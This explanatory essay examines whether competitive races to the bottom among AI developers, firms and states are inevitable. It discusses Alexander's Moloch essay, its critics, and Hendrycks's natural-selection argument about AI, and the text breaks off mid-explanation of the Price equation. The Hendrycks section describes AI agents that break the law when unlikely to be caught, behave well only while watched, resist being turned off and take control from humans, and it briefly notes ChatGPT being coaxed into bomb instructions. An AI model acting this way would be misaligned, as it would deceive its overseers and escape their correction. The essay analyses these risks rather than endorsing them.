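# Moloch and natural selection: is competition among firms, states and AI systems a law of nature?

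## What is claimed when competition is called a law?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence believe that a developer who slows down for safety will lose its place to one who does not. This is one of a family of arguments that competition among firms, states or AI systems favours whichever competitors accept the fewest constraints, whatever the people involved would prefer. A constraint here means any limit a competitor accepts on how it may win, such as a safety test, a law it obeys or a rule against lying. The best-known essay in this family is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the American blogger Scott Alexander, which describes competitions that leave every competitor worse off. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Darwinian reasoning to AI in the paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". Critics answer that such arguments treat arrangements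 that people made, and could change, as facts of nature.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, needs one sentence for the everyday version: if the leading AI companies paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and companies would end up taking more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post. Decker promises that the views are independent of the sponsor.)

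Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expresses a similar worry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but the current version drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Heads of government make a similar argument about rival states. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge.

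### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have a standard model of this predicament called the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other. Two AI developers choosing between being careful and rushing could face the same structure. The numbers below are only illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for each developer.

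| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both rush and each ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had been careful. Neither developer has to be wicked or stupid for this to happen.

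The result depends entirely on the numbers, though. Let a regulator take 2 points from any developer who rushes. Rushing against a careful rival now brings 2, which is less than the 3 from care, and rushing against a rushing rival brings −1, which is less than 0. Both developers are now careful, out of exactly the same self-interest that made them rush before. (With these payoffs any fine above 1 is enough.)

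Repeated rounds can deter rushing, as the fine does. Suppose the same developers meet round after round and can see each other's moves. Each can be careful as long as the other is, and rush permanently once the other has rushed. A betrayal then gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later round, so being careful is the better choice whenever the chance of a further round is above one in three. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a similar strategy, in which a lab stops training on its own and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. The model assumes that developers can see each other's moves, but Irving notes that a company that promises to stop only if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies tend not to do. A worse problem is that a developer who expects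 the winner of the race to gain a permanent and decisive lead expects no later rounds in which it could be punished for rushing.

With more competitors the predicament becomes a multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor gains by sacrificing something they all value, so that all end up worse off. The science communicator Liv Boeree gives an example in *How to kill Moloch* (Waite, 2023). A few people at the front of a concert stand up for a better view, and everyone behind them has to stand too. Soon the whole audience is standing, with no better view than before. A race to the bottom is a multipolar trap repeated over many rounds. Once all competitors have made the same sacrifice, none has an advantage from it, and the next one who wants to get ahead must sacrifice something else.

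### Incentives and selection

Two different things can happen in such a race, and writers often treat them as one. Competitors may change their behaviour in response to incentives, as when a careful lab looks at its rivals, sees that its caution puts it at a disadvantage, and drops a test. Or the labs may all behave as before, while the careful ones shrink or go bankrupt and the careless ones grow. This second process is selection, in which some variants become more common because they survive, grow or get copied more than others. The table above shows only incentives, since no competitor in it goes out of business.

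Selection can shift a market toward careless firms even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose careful firms hold 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while careless firms hold 10% and grow by 10%. After about 47 years the careless firms have half the market, and if the gap in growth rates persists they end up with nearly all of it. If the careful firms grew by 50% a year and the careless by 100%, the careless firms would reach half in under eight years.

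Alexander's sentence on races to the bottom, quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, combines both mechanisms. When one competitor gains by sacrificing a shared value, the others must either sacrifice it too (incentives) or be "replaced by the less scrupulous" (selection). The physicist Max Tegmark, whose views Waite reports, also combines the two in his account of social media, in which companies had to adopt more and more exploitative algorithms or lose revenue and eventually disappear.

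Incentives and selection leave different evidence. If incentives are responsible, the same company has a weaker policy this year than last, whereas under selection each company keeps its policy and the careful companies become fewer or smaller. The remedies also differ. An appeal to conscience might stop a manager from giving way to incentives, but it is useless against selection, because the conscientious managers are the ones whose firms are shrinking. Anyone who claims that the outcome will come about "whatever anyone wants" therefore can't rely on incentives alone and has to argue from selection.

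Selection, however, works only if competitors keep the same traits long enough for differences in growth to add up. Anthropic issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Where companies rewrite their rules that often, incentives and learning probably change behaviour much faster than selection could favour one company over another.

The change in that policy also shows how selection and responses to incentives can mix. Anthropic fears something close to selection, in which careful developers fall behind and stop mattering. But the company was responding to an incentive it anticipated, since it adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up an unconditional promise because it expected careless rivals to get ahead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI credits the company with being honest about its constraints, but worries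 that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, belief in the law will have caused some of the behaviour that the law predicts.

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Some safety-minded people want the "good" companies to race ahead, build up a lead, and use it to work on safety at the last moment. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan as the openly nationalist one, because supporters of both justify accelerating by saying they are the good side. Every competitor can say that, and each one that acts on it gives the others another reason to hurry.

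### Three strengths of claim

"Competition removes constraints" can be a conditional claim, a claim about the present, or a universal claim, and people switch between them without noticing.

The conditional claim is that competition *can* remove constraints under certain conditions, for instance when the payoffs are those in the table and nobody fines the developer who rushes. Hardly anyone disputes this. In *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, the writer Luise Freese (2026) attacks the everyday argument but grants that each company can make "a perfectly rational case for continuing". Freese considers this the textbook reason to have collective rules.

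Whether competition is removing constraints from AI developers now is a factual question that no payoff table can settle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes only that a commercial race to the bottom "can" make the risks of AI more acute. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and calls the existing race for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

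Then on 30 November 2026 Anthropic held back its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. This is thin evidence against the claim that investors punish all restraint at once. Six weeks is short, and investors may have read the delay as a sign of how capable the model is. Karpf also said in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and waiting is less risky for a leader than for a company that is behind.

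The universal claim is that competition will *always* remove constraints in the end, unless something stops competition itself. Fewer people seem to hold this than the rhetoric suggests. Alexander's recent writing is an example. In autumn 2026 Alexander opposed "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that companies that see the danger should stop even if "race dynamics continue anyway", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. That objection is the everyday claim again. But Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks such a pause probably won't happen but is worth trying for. This is a forecast about politics, since someone who thought the race was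 a law of nature would have no reason to try.

### What would make it a law

Here, a law of nature means a claim that holds under any institutions, so neither legislation nor contracts can change it. Whether a contingent claim about competition is true depends on who competes, for what, and under which rules.

Part of the argument about competition does have the first character. If one kind of competitor keeps growing faster than another, it will come to make up most of the population. This is arithmetic, and it applies to both bacteria and banks. But it does not cover safety or honesty. The conclusion that "the careless win" needs a further premise, that careful competitors grow more slowly. Whether that is true depends on the selection environment, which is everything that determines which variants spread, including customers, laws, investors, rivals and physical limits. Amodei describes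 Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The idea is coherent whether or not the company has achieved it, because competition would be just as fierce but selection would favour the careful.

Proponents can argue that the missing premise almost always holds, because a constraint only removes options, and a competitor with all of its rival's options plus a few more can always do at least as well. This reasoning works for a competitor facing a fixed problem alone, but it fails once others respond to what they know about the competitor. A firm that is unable to cheat its customers may win contracts that nobody would sign with a firm free to cheat. Whether a constraint helps or hurts a competitor is therefore an empirical question that has to be settled case by case, and most of the disagreement is about how often it hurts.

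Critics use the word "naturalisation" for describing an arrangement that people made and could change as if it were a fact of nature. Freese argues that "competition is not a force of nature", because markets operate inside rules that determine which forms of competition are allowed. Karpf holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Even Amodei (2026), who heads a company in the AI race, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

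The charge of naturalisation has limits, because an arrangement that people made can still be hard to undo. No single person can change a language or a currency, and an arms race between states with no authority above them may be harder to stop than many natural processes. To show naturalisation, a critic has to identify the rule or institution that produces the result and give some reason to think the result would differ without it.

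### How Moloch came to AI

Moloch appears in the Hebrew Bible as a god to whom people sacrificed children. The name passed through Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* into Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", written in the mid-1950s. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* counts 39 uses of the name in the poem's second part. In 2014 Alexander borrowed it from Ginsberg to describe competition that produces results none of the competitors wants. He personified this competition deliberately, writing that picturing the system as an agent brings out how far it is from being one.

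By 2023 the name Moloch was common in discussions of AI. Tegmark, who helped drive that year's open letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models, used it several times in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Arkimedz's blog post *Understanding Moloch* (2023). Boeree has made videos and a podcast to spread the idea, and defines Moloch as "the demon of competition gone wrong". In 2025 Batu El and James Zou used the name in the title of a paper on language models that compete for audiences.

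In this popular use Moloch nearly always means incentives. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Boeree describes a "trap of misaligned game theoretic incentives" that makes countries pour resources into their armies when all would rather not. In the concert example nobody drops out of the audience, and Boeree blames the "crappy design of the stadium", a contingent cause that an architect could fix. Yet when Waite turns from the stadium to the AI companies, the explanation is that "Moloch wrote the rules of the game", which leaves out any human designer who could change them.

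## What does "Meditations on Moloch" argue?

Alexander published the essay on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. It opens by asking who keeps war, prisons and sweatshops going if nearly everyone hates them. Alexander quotes a joke scripture in which a man complains to a goddess about such evils, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." Alexander argues that people don't stop because each is responding sensibly to what everyone else does. Commentators on Ginsberg's poem often read its Moloch as capitalism. Alexander grants that capitalism is "a big piece" of it but thinks it "doesn't quite fit", and the essay's examples support this, since they include starving rats, tumours and the US Congress.

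Alexander's purest example is an imaginary country with two rules, based on a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Every citizen must take strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. Everybody hates the arrangement, yet it lasts because each citizen expects the others to enforce it. José Luis Ricón, in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015), thinks it would collapse once people discussed it at home. Someone would tell their family over dinner that the system is nonsense, the family, who don't expect to kill each other, would agree, and the talk would spread from household to household. Ricón admits that he has added families and friendships, which the two rules leave out. But every real country has them, which is a fair reason to distrust conclusions from a model without them.

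### Fourteen traps and one pattern

Alexander gives fourteen examples, ten of which involve intense competition: the prisoner's dilemma, an auction whose odd rules lead someone to pay $10 for a dollar bill, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, rats on a crowded island, sweatshops, parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, the spread of farming, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses.

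The essay's rat example is its clearest case of selection. A few rats arrive on an uninhabited island full of food and have time to make art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, even if no artistic rat ever changes its mind. Sects that limit their births or ration the island's nuts disappear in the same way.

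A sweatshop owner faces incentives as well as selection. The owner might like to pay workers more, but that would raise prices, and cheaper rivals would drive the firm into bankruptcy. Ricón suggests instead that owners pay little because they don't much care about their workers. If so, low pay is what the owners want and isn't an example of Moloch. Ricón makes the same objection about government subsidies to corporations, another of the fourteen examples, since the corporations and their employees want them.

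From these cases Alexander extracts one pattern, the race to the bottom, which goes on until no value that anyone could trade away remains.

The pattern of losing one value after another doesn't fit the whole list, though the rats come closest. Ricón asks what value anyone sacrifices in the prisoner's dilemma or the dollar auction, where people just end up with less. By Alexander's own account, the last four examples (education, science, corporate subsidies and Congress) don't fit either. Some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition mild there, and the result is waste that nobody can stop. For instance, no scientist gains by being the first to adopt stricter statistics, because striking results would become rarer. Much of the list therefore supports only the point that sensible choices can add up to a bad outcome.

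### The lake

"Meditations on Moloch" gives the example of a thousand separately owned fish farms that share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month before any damage from pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including the one that produced it, $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own pollution and earns $999, while everyone else's earnings drop to $699. Others see this and copy him.

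| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns | All farms together earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the other farms do, a farm gains $299 by switching off its filter and costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. As long as fewer than 300 farms pollute, the polluters earn more than they did when the lake was clean. If more than 300 pollute, even the polluters earn less than before, but none of them would gain by turning its own filter back on.

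Now suppose an inspector fines any farm that runs without a filter. A fine above $299 makes filtering the better choice for every farm, and then nobody has to pay it. (If the inspector catches a polluter only one month in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990.)

Changing who owns the farms could also keep the lake clean, without changing the law. A filter on one farm saves its owner $1 on each farm they own, so a firm with more than 300 farms gains by filtering all of them. Three firms that split the lake about equally would therefore keep it clean with no law or agreement, while four firms with 250 farms each would ruin it. The firms in both cases are as selfish as Steve, and the price of a filter and the damage from the waste are the same, so the trap comes from the rules and the ownership.

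Alexander also considers a voluntary pact, which fails because each farmer would rather stay out while everyone else signs. Ricón proposes instead a court-enforced contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. No farmer can then stay out and have a clean lake, so each chooses between earning $700 and earning nothing. One stubborn farmer could refuse to sign unless each of the others paid P dollars, and would then earn 700 + 999P while they earned 700 − P. The total would still be $700,000, divided differently, and Ricón leaves it to the courts to decide whether the farmer had a right to pollute.

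Alexander calls the lake example the core of an objection to libertarianism, and Ricón, who sympathises with libertarians, thinks they can answer it. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Alexander describes government in the abstract as agreements plus a way of enforcing them, and the repaired contract has both.

### Four brakes

Alexander gives four reasons why traps haven't made the world much worse than it is, beginning with spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. People have enough resources to spend effort on art or philosophy without somebody more ruthless displacing them.

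Physical limits also stop some races to the bottom early. A slave owner who never let slaves eat or sleep would get less work out of them. Alexander draws on the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient owners often paid their slaves wages because nobody can supervise skilled work with a whip. Moes also argued that the harsher slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Ricón disputes this claim about the South, citing Robert Fogel and a blogger's reading of the later literature, and if he is right, physical limits still allow a great deal of cruelty.

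The third brake is that firms have to please customers and workers, and politicians have to please voters. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall too far or Americans won't buy its beans, and it can't treat workers too badly or they will leave. Alexander stresses that this brake can easily fail. The plantation might discover a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why. A baby boom might bring five applicants for every job, or a robot might pick the beans more cheaply than any worker. And the brake doesn't protect a rare bird on the land if neither the buyers nor the workers care about it. Ricón answers that property rights and lawsuits exist for such cases, but that answer relies on the fourth brake.

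Alexander considers coordination the only good reason of the four. Governments coordinate people, as do guilds, religions, friendships and students who shun a cheat. All of them change individuals' incentives, as the fine does on the lake. But these institutions consist of people who compete for jobs, votes and status, so they can fall into traps of their own. For example, a legislator who could fine Steve may need his campaign donation.

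### What technology does to the brakes

Alexander then argues that technology weakens the limits on competition. Drugs can reduce the need for sleep, and trackers can stop slaves from running away. Robots remove the need to please workers, and people without wages are no use as customers either. Better propaganda lets politicians win votes without governing well. The most drastic change comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which digital minds could copy themselves until they filled all the available hardware, leaving no spare resources.

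Slow human reproduction has so far prevented anything similar. Alexander's test case is Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. Its supporters calculate that if they start at 2% of the population and have eight children per couple, against two for everyone else, they will be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right if the children stay in the movement, but Alexander cites the supporters' own figure that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that holds for Quiverfull, only 1.6 of the eight children stay, which is fewer than the two needed to replace their parents, and the movement shrinks. Having many children doesn't spread a trait if too few of them keep it, a problem that a digital mind copying itself would not have.

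The argument is weakest on coordination. Alexander accepts that technology could "seriously improve coordination efforts" but gives two reasons to expect failure anyway. People are inventing markets that nobody can trace or shut down, and a superintelligence would by definition hold more than half of all power. The second reason holds only if the superintelligence isn't on the side of the people trying to coordinate. Technology can also work against cheats, because better instruments make it easier for countries to check on each other. Ricón credits such checks, along with a shared preference for avoiding war, for the shrinking of nuclear stockpiles.

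### Land, Bostrom and the Gardener

Alexander compares the process to a river and describes two ways it could end. A superintelligence may pursue some worthless goal and destroy everything else on the way, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears. Or emulated human minds may compete, in a world that Hanson has described, until they have edited out everything in themselves except competitiveness. Alexander takes from Bostrom the idea that the last thing they could lose is consciousness. Such a society, which Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", would be full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

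The philosopher Nick Land shares Alexander's diagnosis but welcomes the process and recommends submitting to it. Land uses the word "Gnon", from "Nature and Nature's God", for laws that ruin any civilisation that defies them. Alexander replies that winning is no evidence of goodness, since evolution also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Obedience doesn't guarantee safety either, because the next round of competition can destroy the obedient too. Alexander has much more sympathy for the blogger Warg Franklin, who wants to isolate one well-ordered society from the competition. But that society would still face its neighbours' armies, trade, diseases and ideas, and it would have to join the competition, spend ever more on keeping them out, or fall.

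Alexander therefore wants a "Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and Bostrom describes how one might arise. A machine that can design better machines might get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress every rival. If it shared human values, those values could flourish without competition eroding them. Ricón points out that this plan requires solving two very hard problems: building a superintelligence and making it good.

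### Tendency and inevitability

Alexander alternates between describing a tendency that people can resist and an outcome that nobody can avoid, sometimes within a page. His summary of the race to the bottom carefully describes a tendency, saying that the system is "likely" to lose the sacrificed value and that the loss is unavoidable only "given insufficient coordination". The four brakes also fit this description, as does his remark that people can change incentives, just as they can build canals, though only when they have an incentive to do so.

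Elsewhere Alexander drops these qualifications, though his examples support only the qualified argument. He says that farming "inevitably" displaced foraging, and that competitors keep trading away values until human ingenuity can't find a way to make things worse. He also writes that "Business practices are set by Moloch, no one else has any choice", soon after explaining how coffee buyers and coffee pickers limit what a plantation can do.

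The passages about the far future are harder to classify. They predict ruin "absent an extraordinary effort", by which Alexander means the Gardener. In other words, they predict that all the ordinary limits on competition will fail and that one remedy could work. The fourteen examples give this prediction little support, because most of them come from a world in which those limits still hold.

Ricón objects to grouping pollution and unsafe factories with digital minds and superintelligence. Somebody knows how to solve the first two problems, but in 2015 nobody knew how to handle the other two. Ricón thinks that listing many problems with known solutions makes the others look like more of the same.

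### Are people and markets really like that?

Ricón also thinks Alexander has misdescribed the solvable problems. Most real dilemmas repeat, and even prisoners often cooperate in them. The threat of permanent retaliation could keep the lake clean, just as it could keep two AI developers careful. A defector would earn $999 once and nothing afterwards, so filtering is the better choice whenever the chance of another month is above about 30%. But a single careless farmer among a thousand is enough to make the arrangement collapse.

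People also care about each other. Ricón suggests that solving the problem takes little more than lowering the assumed selfishness from 100% to 95%. This could mean that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. A filter is then worth about $51 to its owner, $1 in saved damage and $50 in satisfaction at the neighbours' savings, but it costs $300. To justify buying one, the farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. The level of kindness Ricón proposes would not be enough by itself to get this lake cleaned, but it might well get the farmers to a meeting where they could draw up the contract.

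Perfect competition, in which a firm can afford no deviation at all, is rare as well. PayPal and its rival X.com were working themselves to exhaustion against each other until they merged in March 2000. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, faced with falling demand, formed a cartel and shrank together. (Their customers may have been less pleased about it than Ricón is.)

Ricón's best point is that people, unlike evolution, can foresee a threat such as a meteorite and prepare for it. A firm can also copy a competitor's better idea without first going bankrupt. These are strong reasons not to treat markets as natural selection, but they don't remove the incentives. Steve can foresee that the lake will be ruined and still gain by switching off his filter. Foresight helps when it leads people to change those incentives, for example by setting up a court.

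In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's list of traps to see how many have actually come about. Coffee isn't routinely poisoned, most cells aren't cancerous, local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies. Mowshowitz argues that so many exceptions can't be luck, and that the interesting question is what causes them. He thinks the pessimistic assumption that anyone who can sacrifice something to become more competitive must do so treats the world as though it had perfect competition, which in economics means many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge and no transport costs.

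The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, condenses the reply to two premises and a conclusion. Perfect competition destroys every value except the one people compete for, and other values remain, so competition is imperfect. The first premise claims more than the economics supports. Perfect competition pushes prices down to the cost of production, which leaves firms with nothing to spend on voluntary generosity, but customers keep the savings, and wages fall to subsistence only if workers are abundant. A law that binds every firm equally also survives, since no firm loses to a rival by obeying it. Alexander could accept the conclusion without conceding anything, because the dream time is a period of imperfect competition and the disagreement is over how long it can last.

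Mowshowitz also suspects, though he says he hasn't proved it, that people usually give up what they value so that others will see them do it, and rarely because the sacrifice makes them more efficient. If he is right, many sacrifices that people blame on competition are displays of loyalty, and an organisation could stop making them without performing worse.

Both critics make an exception for advanced AI. Mowshowitz concedes that the usual defences won't work against an artificial general intelligence, and Ricón writes that people are "quite safe until those problems hit us".

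### Slack

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander returned to the subject using Mowshowitz's term "slack". Slack means spare resources or freedom from pressure that let a competitor survive without doing everything possible to win. Alexander imagines a planet of blind animals that could evolve eyes in three steps. Each step makes an animal need 1% more food, and none is any use without the other two. Under total competition, an animal with only the first part always dies, because its neighbours without that part are slightly fitter. Eyes can evolve only where competition is loose enough for some slightly worse animals to live. In the 2014 essay the leanest sect of rats always took the island, but in this example the leanest animals stay blind, and a population that had more slack could outdo them.

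Alexander explains the history of Japanese cars the same way. Tariffs protected Toyota while it was still worse than the American firms and was developing a new production method. American tariffs were low enough for Toyota to win customers in the United States later, and the American firms eventually copied Toyota. Too much protection would have removed the pressure to improve. A commenter on the essay objects that providing slack is the easy part. An evolving population or a research laboratory can go in an enormous number of directions, nearly all of them useless, and protection alone doesn't help it choose among them.

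No competitor can create slack alone without falling behind, so Alexander looks for it in competition on two levels. Selection between groups can favour constraints within them, provided that the group has shared rules and some way of punishing those who break them. Foxes have neither, so they breed until they run out of rabbits and starve. Cells in a body would each leave more descendants by turning cancerous, but bodies compete with other bodies, and those whose genes restrain their cells do better. Similarly, a firm whose executives spend their days on office politics loses to a firm with rules that reward useful work. Competition within a firm can also harm it. At Sears, chief executive Eddie Lampert made the departments trade with each other as if in a free market, which contributed to the company's collapse.

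Alexander hedges this argument heavily. He says universities *should* converge on whatever tenure rules produce the best research, but politics and resistance to change may prevent it, and he calls his historical examples "ungrounded". *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a post by a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, adds that the best balance can shift. In its parable, the quarrelsome Spartans lose a war to the cooperative Athenians because the Spartan generals can't agree on a plan. The Athenians then grow gentle over a thousand years and fall to the Macedonians.

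Selection between groups also requires several groups, some of which fail while others with better rules survive. Bodies, firms and universities meet that condition, but humanity as a whole does not. If every state and every company is in the same trap, no better-run rival exists to replace them.

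## How does the natural-selection argument about AI work?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to change AI systems much as it changed the rats on Alexander's island. One premise of the argument is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between armed forces weakens people's attempts to keep the systems safe. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them. (He finds it deeply alarming that some technologists would welcome this.)

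The conclusion depends on both premises. Strong selection for considerate systems would benefit people, and developers could correct the effects of weak selection for selfish ones. The paper mostly uses hedges such as "may" and "likely", but in lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks writes that selection "will dominate" and that some misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people want) is inevitable.

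### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent pass on its own information at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, takes control of an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this leave more offspring, though they intend no harm. An AI system could likewise be selfish without wanting anything. Hendrycks's examples include a chatbot that its owner can't bear to lose because it imitates a dead relative, and a system that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed.

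A bee that dies stinging an intruder also counts as selfish in terms of the information it carries, because the sting protects relatives in the hive that carry much of the same information. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it is generous to other AIs but not to people.

Such a broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend and the conclusion less frightening. Even a combine harvester that puts farmhands out of work is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks also accepts that a selfish agent needn't seek power or even preserve itself. Elephants, for example, evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators. To show that selfish AI systems would be catastrophic, the argument therefore also needs the claim that deceiving people and gaining power would help them spread. Hendrycks gives a plausible case for part of this claim. A company is less likely to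 turn off a system that is built into its daily operations than one that is easy to turn off.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection: members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. These conditions don't require genes. For example, after users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, Microsoft built its later browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread through a rival company without biological reproduction.

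Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three conditions:

- **Variation.** Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will adapt it to different tasks. A group of varied systems also tends to make more accurate predictions than a single one, and a single fault is less likely to disable all of them. Hendrycks finds this future more realistic than the older scenario in which one all-powerful AI escapes from a laboratory and takes over the world.
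- **Retention.** Developers copy systems, modify them and imitate their rivals' systems. Even a model that they train from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before.
- **Differing rates of spread.** People adopt some systems more than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to remove.

Hendrycks adds that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems could pass through many generations in minutes.

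Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that showing AI meets them proves little. Hendrycks also applies them to languages, musical genres and car designs, and notes that regulations can influence which car designs spread. The conditions imply that some variants will become more common, but not which ones. Hendrycks argues that because AI meets them, the degree of AI risk depends on how intense the selection is. Selection does vary in intensity, but the risk also depends on which traits are favored, since intense selection can favor harmlessness.

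Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must be part of the reason its bearers spread. Suppose the richest developer happens to be careless, and its systems spread because it can afford more computers. Carelessness becomes more common, but this doesn't meet the stricter conditions, because a careful developer's systems would have spread just as fast with the same budget.

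### Fewer constraints, more options

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and "side-constraints" on how to pursue them. A responsible company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and it is unlikely to be caught. Hendrycks expects it to outcompete the first agent when it does so, even if that is rare, and therefore to spread.

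As with firms, an agent known to be unable to cheat may win business because of it. But customers have to be able to tell which agents can cheat, and Hendrycks argues that selection works badly against agents that behave well only while someone is watching. Volkswagen's cars, for example, ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who says that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people hold back when punishment is likely and still have children.

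Hendrycks also claims that competition has eroded safety throughout the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by following explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, in the 2010s, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. Within two hours it was beating typical human players, but the reasons for its moves were much harder to follow. Large language models then learned from text with even less human design, and their makers didn't foresee some of the abilities they acquired. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks writes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it.

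This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition made them do it, since a developer with no rivals would also have preferred a program that plays better and can learn several games. Opacity is dangerous because people find bad behaviour less often in a system they can't inspect, though an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish. A small calculation shows how much this lower detection rate could matter.

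### The Price equation

In the 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change during copying. Hendrycks cites it as the mathematical basis for applying Darwin's ideas outside biology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a form that comes to this, with capital letters for averages:

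W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- **z** is the trait of one member of the population. Let it be 1 for a lax agent, which has few constraints, and 0 for a strict one. The average, **Z**, is then the share of lax agents.
- **ΔZ** is the change in that share from one round of copying to the next.
- **w** is the number of copies a member leaves in the next round, which biologists call its fitness, and **W** is the average of w.
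- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait, the average of w × z minus W × Z. It is positive if lax agents leave more copies than strict ones, and it measures selection.
- **Δz** is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. **E(w × Δz)** averages this over the population, giving more weight to members with more copies. It is zero if every copy is like its original.

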